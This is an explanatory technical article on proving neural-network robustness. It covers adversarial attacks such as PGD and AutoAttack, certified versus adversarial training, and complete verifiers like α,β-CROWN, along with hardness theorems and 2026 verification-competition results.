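# Proving the robustness of large neural networks: certified training compared with complete verification and adversarial training

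## What does it mean to prove that a network is robust?

Robustness verification is machine-learning research that tries to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. It grew out of a weakness that researchers described in image classifiers in the early 2010s. Someone who knows a network's inner workings can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network names the wrong object. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When they shifted the pixel brightness values of each test image in a single calculated step, by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

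There are two main ways to train a network against this weakness. Adversarial training feeds the network images altered by an attack. Certified training trains the network so that finding a proof of its robustness afterwards takes little computation. Comparing the two requires a precise definition of what such a proof would establish.

### Margins and allowed changes

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels. It computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. We write s(x, i) for the score of class i on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin over a rival class i is s(x, y) − s(x, i), and the prediction is correct when every margin is positive. If a cat picture scores 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", the margin over "dog" is 1.5.

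The set of changes to guard against is usually a ball containing every image x′ within a distance ε of the original, where ε is called the perturbation radius. The ball's shape depends on the measure of distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value, so the ball is a box, and a radius of 2/255 lets every colour value move by up to 2 of its 255 steps at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Most measurements of certified training use ℓ∞.

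Local robustness at x then has a compact definition. Let

M(x, ε) = the minimum of s(x′, y) − s(x′, i) over all x′ in the ball and all rivals i ≠ y.

The network is robust at x when M(x, ε) > 0, which means that the correct class scores higher than every other class on every allowed image.

Local robustness concerns only one image and the ball around it, so proving it for thousands of test images doesn't guarantee it for a new one. The proof also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as a rotation that moves many pixel values far outside the ball.

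The ball contains too many images to check one by one. At a radius of 2/255, each of the 3,072 values can take five levels (two down, two up, or unchanged), which makes about 10^2147 images around a single picture. Instead of computing M by listing cases, researchers use two approaches, one that bounds it from above and one that bounds it from below.

### Attacks bound the margin from above

An attack searches the ball for an image with a low margin. Any image it finds is in the ball, so its margin is an upper bound on the true minimum, M. A single image with a margin below zero proves that the network is not robust on that ball.

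The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the basis of both testing and training. Its ℓ∞ form is as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient's sign gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by one small step in that direction.
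4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeat from step 2.

Attacking a network gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a more thorough attack can lower that bound even though the network hasn't changed. One network for small colour photographs kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of the PGD attack at radius 8/255, and 45.8% against 20 steps. A digit network's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack was increased from 40 steps from one starting point to 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

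Mądry and colleagues thought a search with projected gradient descent (PGD) was nearly sufficient, at least for attacks that rely on gradients. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The larger problem was that PGD fails on some networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published model whose scores were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD therefore had no direction to follow, and the model looked robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the attack work far better.

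Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack brought accuracy below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models by more than 10%. It has since become the standard way to test robustness, though Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum check, not as the strongest possible attack. Withstanding it is good evidence that a network is robust, but not proof.

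### Verifiers bound it from below

A verifier computes a lower bound on M, the smallest margin over the ball. It typically replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce over the ball with a larger but simpler set, called a relaxation, and finds the smallest margin in that set. The larger set contains every real output, so its smallest margin can't exceed M. If this lower bound is positive, so is M, and the network is robust at that image against every attack within the ball, including those that nobody has invented yet.

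A negative lower bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust, because the low margin may belong to a point of the relaxation that no real image produces. Suppose an attack on the cat picture gets the margin down to 0.4, while a verifier can only show that it never falls below −0.9. The true minimum lies between these two values, so we still don't know whether the network is robust on this image.

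A verifier is sound if it never labels a non-robust input robust. A sound verifier is called incomplete if it is fast but may return "unknown", and complete if it would decide every case given unlimited time. Complete verifiers usually work by splitting the problem into ever smaller cases (branch and bound). *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, explains that complete verification is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. It also notes that an attack that never missed an adversarial example would itself be a complete verifier.

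Under a time limit, a complete verifier can also return "unknown", so knowing that it is complete in theory is of little help in predicting how many images it will settle by the deadline.

### Three accuracies and a ratio

Published results count images, so the bounds on M turn into percentages of a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a named attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within the time allowed. The quantity of real interest, true robust accuracy, is usually out of reach, but it can't escape the other two:

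certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The left inequality holds because the verifier is sound, so every image it certifies is robust. The right one holds because a robust image has no adversarial example in its ball, so no attack can succeed on it. Both steps assume the same images, norm and radius throughout, which is not always true of published tables. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 32.6% certified accuracy and only 32.3% attack accuracy for one network. This doesn't contradict the inequalities, because the first figure covers 500 test images and the second covers all 10,000.

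The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly but that the attack fails to break and the verifier fails to prove robust. A working measure of this gap is certified accuracy divided by attack accuracy, here called practical completeness, which is not an established term. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, 70 of those survive the attack, and the verifier proves 63 of the 70 robust within its time limit. Practical completeness is then 63/70, or 90%. The other seven images remain undecided, so true robust accuracy lies between 63% and 70%.

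The practical completeness ratio depends on the tools as well as the network, since a stronger attack shrinks the denominator and a longer time limit can raise the numerator. It also doesn't measure how accurate the network is, so it needs to be reported with standard accuracy. A classifier that answers "frog" to every picture gives the same answer under any attack, and a verifier could prove this immediately. With ten equally common classes, it would score 10% on all the accuracies and 100% on practical completeness. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into this kind of fixed answer when they trained them against PGD.

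### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Training for robustness makes the worst loss in each ball small instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training images (x, y), of [ the maximum over x′ in the ball around x of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as computing M, so every practical method uses a substitute. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can be written purely in terms of margins as log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the margin over rival i. This loss rises whenever a margin falls, so upper and lower bounds on the margins give lower and upper bounds, respectively, on the worst-case loss.

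The cat picture illustrates this if "dog" is the only other class. Its unperturbed margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. The attack's margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51, and the verifier's bound of −0.9 gives 1.24, so the worst-case loss is between 0.51 and 1.24. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each image and minimises the resulting loss, while certified training usually minimises the upper bound from the verifier.

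Only the upper bound can guarantee that the worst-case loss is small. A lower bound close to zero doesn't guarantee this, because the attack may have missed the worst point. But a loose upper bound can penalize a network for errors that no allowed perturbation can cause, which is one reason to expect certified training to reduce accuracy. Many recent methods blend the two bounds, and the blend is no longer guaranteed to lie above the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the eventual certificate, because a sound verifier issues it after training, whatever the training loss was.

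### The usual test bench

Most results come from a handful of image collections, always with the same few radii.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Images for testing | Usual ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 or 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 10,000 | 1/255 |
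| ImageNet, scaled down | photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others: 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to about 76 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Such large radii are workable because the digits are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so 0.5 is a natural upper limit.

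The network is nearly always CNN7, in the version used in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi et al., 2021). It has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two linear layers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses it. The layer sizes listed in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) add up to about 17.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10, of which 16.8 million are in a single linear layer. For a verifier, the parameter count matters less than the number of ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The difficulty comes mainly from activations whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. CNN7 has about 230,000 activations, according to *Faster Verified Explanations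 for Neural Networks* (2025).

Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. The proofs for those images remain valid, but the reported percentages are somewhat optimistic as a forecast for new images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the results were worse.

### A complete verifier that proves almost nothing

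De Palma compared two CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The first, trained adversarially, classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and 73.3% withstood AutoAttack. A complete verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved the network robust on only six of the first 500 test images (1.2%). The second network had the same architecture but was trained with a certified-training loss and some guidance from the first. Its standard accuracy was lower, at 81.6%, as was its accuracy under attack, at 70.7%, but the same verifier proved it robust on 64.4% of the same 500 images. The second network's practical completeness over the full test set is 91%. The first network's is roughly 2%, an estimate because its verified accuracy and attack accuracy were measured on different sets of images.

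The first network does slightly better than the second against AutoAttack, but its proof rate is about fifty times lower. It may be robust on most of the images where AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, with the proofs out of reach, or AutoAttack may be missing adversarial examples that exist. The two figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A much weaker verifier can do well on a network trained to be verified. Kaulen and colleagues trained a CNN7 purely on interval bounds, the simplest form of certified training, and checked it with an incomplete verifier that never splits a problem into cases. At the same radius on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 53.2% of the images robust, while 57.5% were still classified correctly under attack. But the network's standard accuracy was 67.4%, lower than the 88.2% of the adversarially trained network, on which the complete verifier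 could prove few images robust.

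## How does a complete verifier work, and why does its cost grow so fast?

On De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7, a complete verifier proved almost nothing within its time limit. The verifier spends its time working through separate cases created by the network's ReLU neurons.

A ReLU neuron with input z and output h is on when z is positive (h = z) and off when z is negative (h = 0). In both states h depends linearly on z, and the switch between them is the only nonlinear step in the network. Once we know the state of every neuron, the whole network is one linear function of the image. Finding the smallest margin over an ℓ∞ ball is then a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear conditions), which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

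Many neurons are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off for every image in the ball. A neuron is unstable if the verifier's bounds can't rule out either state. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k patterns of on and off, each with its own linear program. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million patterns, and a hundred allow about 10^30.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the difficulty. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), with outputs h₁ and h₂, and the margin is 0.25 + h₁ − h₂. The two outputs are equal for every x, so the margin is always 0.25 and the network is robust.

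Interval arithmetic can't prove this. It bounds h₁ and h₂ separately between 0 and 1, then combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ to get 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75, although no x produces that combination. Splitting the input range at x = 0 makes the proof possible. To the right of the split, both neurons are on and the margin is 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. To the left, both are off and the margin is again 0.25. Two unstable neurons have four possible on/off patterns, but here the two patterns with one neuron on and the other off contain only x = 0.

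### Exact encodings

Early complete verifiers encoded the whole network as exact conditions and passed them to a solver. Katz and colleagues built *Reluplex* (2017), an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions describe a counterexample, so the network is robust if no values satisfy them all. For the two-neuron network, the conditions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and 0.25 + h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.

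Reluplex keeps a value for every variable, even when some values violate conditions, and repairs the violations step by step, as Bunel and colleagues explain in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). It might start from x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.25, which violates only h₂ = ReLU(x). Raising x to 0.25 repairs that condition but violates h₁ = ReLU(x), and raising h₁ to 0.25 pushes the margin back above zero. When repairs don't settle whether a solution exists, Reluplex splits the problem on a neuron's state. After it has split on both neurons, none of the remaining linear problems has a solution, which completes the proof.

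The other common encoding is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), on networks for power systems, encodes h = max(0, z) with a variable r that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·r, h ≤ z − l·(1 − r).

Setting r = 1 forces h = z, and setting r = 0 forces h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If we let r take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Eliminating r then leaves three conditions:

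h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Plotted against z, these conditions enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper edge is (x + 1)/2. The lowest margin the relaxation allows is −0.25, which occurs at x = 0 with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. This improves on −0.75 but is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. A mixed-integer solver closes the gap by fixing the r variables to 0 or 1 and solving again, which is a form of branch and bound.

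### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Solving a linear program for every case is slow, and the solvers gain little from graphics processors (GPUs). The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition this year, bounds each case with less computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts, the oldest of which is CROWN, a method of linear bound propagation.

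CROWN writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and works backwards. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line that lies below the ReLU if the neuron's weight in the sum is positive and above it if the weight is negative, so the new sum can't exceed the true margin. This sum is linear in that layer's inputs, which are themselves linear in the previous layer's outputs. CROWN rewrites the sum in terms of those outputs and repeats the process until the sum depends only on the image x. The result is a lower bound on the margin of the form a·x + c. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the image x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

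The line above the ReLU is the upper edge of the triangle. The line below it is αz, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. For the two-neuron network this gives

margin ≥ 0.25 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + (α − 0.5)x,

and the minimum over x from −1 to 1 is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 gives −0.75, no better than intervals, while a slope of 0.5 gives −0.25, the same as the triangle relaxation. The α part of the verifier searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It can stop the search at any point without losing soundness, because every slope in the range gives a true lower bound.

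No slope gives a bound better than −0.25 here, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on neuron 1 and bounds the half where that neuron is on, so that x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x. CROWN's bound is now 0.25 + x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + 0.5x. Plain CROWN can't use the condition x ≥ 0, so it minimises this over the full range from −1 to 1 and gets −0.75, at x = −1, which is outside this half.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added a term, −βx, to the bound, where β is at least zero. Within this half, βx is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the bound, which therefore stays valid. The bound becomes −0.25 + (0.5 − β)x, and setting β = 0.5 raises its minimum from −0.75 to −0.25. The other half works the same way with the signs reversed. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the ranges of the neurons' inputs held fixed, the best α and β give exactly the value that a linear-programming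 solver would find.

Both halves are still at −0.25, because the line above h₂ hasn't moved. A verifier that recalculated neuron 2's range under the condition x ≥ 0 would find it always on and get 0.25 at once. But in Wang and colleagues' formulas, a neuron's range accounts only for splits in earlier layers, and these two neurons share a layer. The verifier therefore splits on neuron 2 as well, and gets 0.25 in all four cases.

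On a real network the procedure is the same, with many more neurons:

1. Bound the margin over the whole ball, adjusting the slopes α. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
3. Bound each case, adjusting α and β. A positive bound settles the case. A bound that rises without limit shows that no input meets the case's conditions.
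4. Split the unsettled cases again. Stop when none is left, when an input with a negative margin turns up, or when time runs out.

The method is complete because, after enough splits, no neuron in a case is unstable and the relaxation is exact.

The search runs much faster with the bound that is quicker to compute. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness questions about a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour for each. An older verifier that solves linear programs averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the questions. With the same rule for picking neurons, β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. It was about 5,000 times faster per branch, partly because it ran on a GPU. A better rule, which tests a few promising neurons and keeps the one that improves the bound most, cut the average to about 208,000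 branches and the timeouts to 3%.

Eighteen unstable neurons have 262,144 possible patterns, so even 208,000 branches would not cover them all. Branch and bound works on larger problems only when the bounds turn positive early, because one calculation then settles an enormous number of patterns.

### What the hardness theorems prove

No known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time on every network, and theoretical results give reason to expect that none exists. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The problem is to decide whether a network of ReLU and purely linear neurons has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others. In robustness verification, such an input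 is an adversarial example. "NP-complete" means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Katz and colleagues used the adversarial input as the solution to check, but did not show that it could always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off neurons. Given the pattern, a linear program can quickly determine whether a matching input exists. The ReLU neurons are therefore what makes the problem hard, since capping their number makes it solvable in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

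The proof that the problem is hard turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs per input compute its distance from ½, which equals ½ only when the input is 0 or 1. One ReLU per clause outputs zero if the clause holds and a positive number if it fails. The network's output y is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause outputs, so it cannot exceed n/2 and equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

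This can be restated as a robustness question, where the margin is n/2 − y and the inputs range over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. The margin falls to zero somewhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network has only one hidden layer and 2n + m ReLUs, so being shallow doesn't make a network easy to verify. In an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange extended the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

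Even approximating the answer is hard. If the smallest change that fools a network has size r₀ and an algorithm certifies a smaller radius r, the approximation ratio is r₀/r. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n on networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so roughly speaking, any fast method must certify a radius about nine times too small on some networks of that size.

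The theorem by Weng and colleagues applies to changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the input values. It doesn't cover the ℓ∞ balls used in most measurements, though Li and colleagues' survey repeats the result without naming the norm. Under the stronger assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time, Weng and colleagues also ruled out algorithms that are somewhat slower than polynomial.

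All of these theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs use networks that encode puzzles rather than networks trained on images, so they don't establish whether trained networks are typically hard to verify. Measured difficulty varies enormously. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake verified a digit network with 4,804 ReLUs at radius 0.1. On average, about 121 of them were possibly unstable, which allows around 10^36 patterns, yet the solver needed only 3.5 seconds per image. That network's training had used bounds from a relaxation. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture took about a hundred times longer. Across their networks, solving time correlated much more closely with the number of unstable ReLUs than with the total number.

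### The convex relaxation barrier

The whole method depends on bounds turning positive early, so tightening the bounds is a natural way to speed it up. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers shares a limit on how tight their bounds can be. The family contains every verifier that replaces each activation separately with a convex set (one without dents or holes), given a range for that activation's input. It includes CROWN and interval arithmetic. For a ReLU, the tightest such set is a triangle. No verifier in the family can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses triangles throughout, with the best ranges that such programs can find for every neuron. Several verifiers reformulated the problem through its dual, but Salman and colleagues proved that this leads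 to the same limit.

In the two-neuron example, the limit is −0.25. Each triangle is as tight as possible for its own neuron, but treating the neurons separately ignores that h₁ and h₂ are equal.

To test whether the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle problem exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster. They compared it with a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for MNIST digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The ceiling is attack accuracy, where the attack is the solver's own search for adversarial examples.

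| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Ceiling on robust accuracy | Proved by mixed-integer solver | Proved by best triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 98.0% | 89.8% | 86.5% | 73.6% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| adversarial | 0.05 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 96.7% | 83.8% | 65.6% | 38.4% |
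| on relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 95.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% |

On the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, even the best triangle bound proved robustness for fewer than half of the images that might be robust. On the network trained on bounds, which had nearly the same standard accuracy, the triangle bound fell only about three points short of the exact answer. The barrier therefore limits how tight a bound can be on a given network, but training can still produce networks on which the triangle bound is nearly exact. Salman and colleagues make the same point.

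They also estimated the largest safe radius for ten images from each dataset. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change PGD found that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times the radius certified by the relaxations. PGD may have missed smaller changes, so this gap may overstate the looseness of the bounds by an unknown amount.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a tighter relaxation to overcome this barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation uses only the range of the sum z, whereas the tighter one covers the neuron together with the individual inputs that make up z.

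### Constraints on several neurons at once

Splitting on neurons is one way past the barrier, since each split removes a triangle. Another is to add a condition that links several neurons, such as h₂ ≤ h₁ in the two-neuron example. Every real input satisfies this condition, but the point that made the bound too loose, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, does not. Adding the condition to the triangle relaxation raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25 without any split.

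A large network has far too many groups of neurons to search them all for useful constraints. Li and colleagues estimate that multi-neuron relaxations take between about l·w³ and 2^(l·w) operations in a network with l layers of w neurons, depending on how many constraints the user allows. The lower figure is about the same as for propagating linear bounds.

Without splitting, such constraints do much better than plain CROWN but may still leave many images unproved. Wang and colleagues tested several verifiers on an adversarially trained network, using 200 images of digits and a radius of 0.3. CROWN proved 1.0% of the images robust in a tenth of a second each. PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron constraints but no splitting, proved 44.5% and averaged 136 seconds per image. Branch and bound with β-CROWN, which computes a huge number of fast bounds instead of a few slow ones, proved 70.5% and averaged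 21 seconds. That is not far below the 76.5% of images that survived a PGD attack.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in a verifier called MN-BaB. It computes multi-neuron constraints and gives each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. Each bound then takes more computation, but the search needs fewer of them. MN-BaB also uses the constraints to choose where to split. It prefers neurons whose constraints affect the bound most, and weighs the expected improvement against the computation the split requires.

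The combination helped most on hard networks. On ResNet8-A, an adversarially trained residual network for CIFAR-10, β-CROWN proved 18 of the first 100 test images robust at radius 1/255, averaging 497 seconds. MN-BaB proved 23 and averaged 371 seconds, even though each of its bounds took longer to compute. Attacks set an upper limit of 70 robust images, so 47 remained unresolved.

Cutting planes, a related idea from integer programming, are extra linear conditions that remove part of the relaxation without removing any solution that still matters. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now uses two cutting-plane methods. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives new ones from cases that the search has already proved.

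BICCOS can use what the verifier proves in one branch to tighten the bounds in others. If the verifier has proved the case with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, no counterexample has that combination, so the verifier can exclude it everywhere else. In the mixed-integer encoding, this condition is r₁ ≤ r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the on/off variables. As with multi-neuron constraints, each added condition increases the computation in the bounding step. BICCOS solved some larger benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods couldn't handle.

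### Why some networks have so many unstable neurons

None of these methods changes the number of unstable neurons at the start of the search. The effect of the radius on this number is easiest to calculate in the first layer. A neuron there computes z = w·x + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, z ranges from z₀ − ε‖w‖₁ to z₀ + ε‖w‖₁, where z₀ is its value on the original image. The neuron is unstable when this range extends to both sides of zero, which happens when |z₀| < ε‖w‖₁. Doubling the radius doubles the width of the range, so more neurons are unstable.

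The first three rows of the table show how much this can matter. They describe the same network, which has only 200 hidden neurons, at three different radii. After an hour, the mixed-integer solver had left about 3% of the images undecided at radius 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05.

Depth adds neurons and makes their ranges harder to calculate. A verifier computes each layer's ranges from the bounds on earlier layers, so any looseness in those bounds carries forward and grows, as Salman and colleagues point out. A neuron deep in the network may stay on for every image in the ball, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable if its computed range includes zero. On Ferrari and colleagues' ResNet6-A, MN-BaB proved 55 of the first 100 images robust, out of at most 75. On ResNet8-A, which has one more residual block, it proved 23 out of at most 70. This comparison covers only one pair of networks.

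The effect of adversarial training depends on what we compare it with. Its loss is computed from the network's output on individual attacked images, so it doesn't directly penalize neurons for switching on and off elsewhere in the ball. Training on bounds does, because these unstable neurons loosen the bound. This contrast fits the hundredfold difference in solving time that Tjeng and colleagues found between two networks with the same architecture.

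However, adversarial training seems to make verification easier than ordinary training does. At radius 0.05 in the table, the solver left 5% of images undecided on the adversarially trained network and 41% on the ordinary one. Weng and colleagues used a fast linear bound on a digit-recognition network with layers of 1,024 neurons, and the radius they could certify rose from 0.018 to 0.147 after adversarial training. These experiments measured solving times and proofs, not the number of unstable neurons, so they are indirect evidence about the cause.

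Each split is also less useful when many neurons are unstable. Ferrari and colleagues observe that fixing one neuron out of many hardly changes the bound, so the search has to go deeper before it can settle any case, and each further level can double the number of cases. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) notes that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

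Regularisation, which penalises a network for complexity during training, can make the network much easier to verify without changing its architecture. Ferrari and colleagues trained ResNet6-B, a version of ResNet6-A with a different regularisation strength. Its standard accuracy was five points lower, at 79%, but MN-BaB proved robustness for 67 of the 71 images that might be robust. It took 38 seconds on average, compared with 171 seconds on ResNet6-A, where it left 20 of the 75 such images undecided.

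## How large are the networks that verifiers handle today?

Ferrari and colleagues tested their verifier in 2022 on a handful of residual networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs many verifiers on the same networks under the same time limits, gives a broader and more recent picture. Under the 2026 rules, described by Ladner and colleagues, a case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Related cases form a benchmark, which may take up to six hours in total. Each team chooses one of three rented machines that cost the same, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores instead. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

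Thirteen tools took part this year, and the main track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. That figure says little about large networks, because nearly a third of the cases concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

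### Why parameter counts mislead

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN, generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
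| TLL, lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network in the table has no undecided cases and the smallest ones have the most, so the number of parameters does not determine how hard a network is to verify.

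VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014. In some of its 18 cases only one pixel can change, and in others every pixel can. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons in the first layer unaffected, because each takes input from only a small patch of the image. Few neurons can then become unstable, however many parameters the network has. The full-image cases may also have few unstable neurons, since almost every neuron is stable at a small enough radius, but the competition report doesn't give the radius. α,β-CROWN finished many of the 18 cases in about nine seconds each, so they probably needed little or no splitting. Three other tools proved 15 or 16 cases each.

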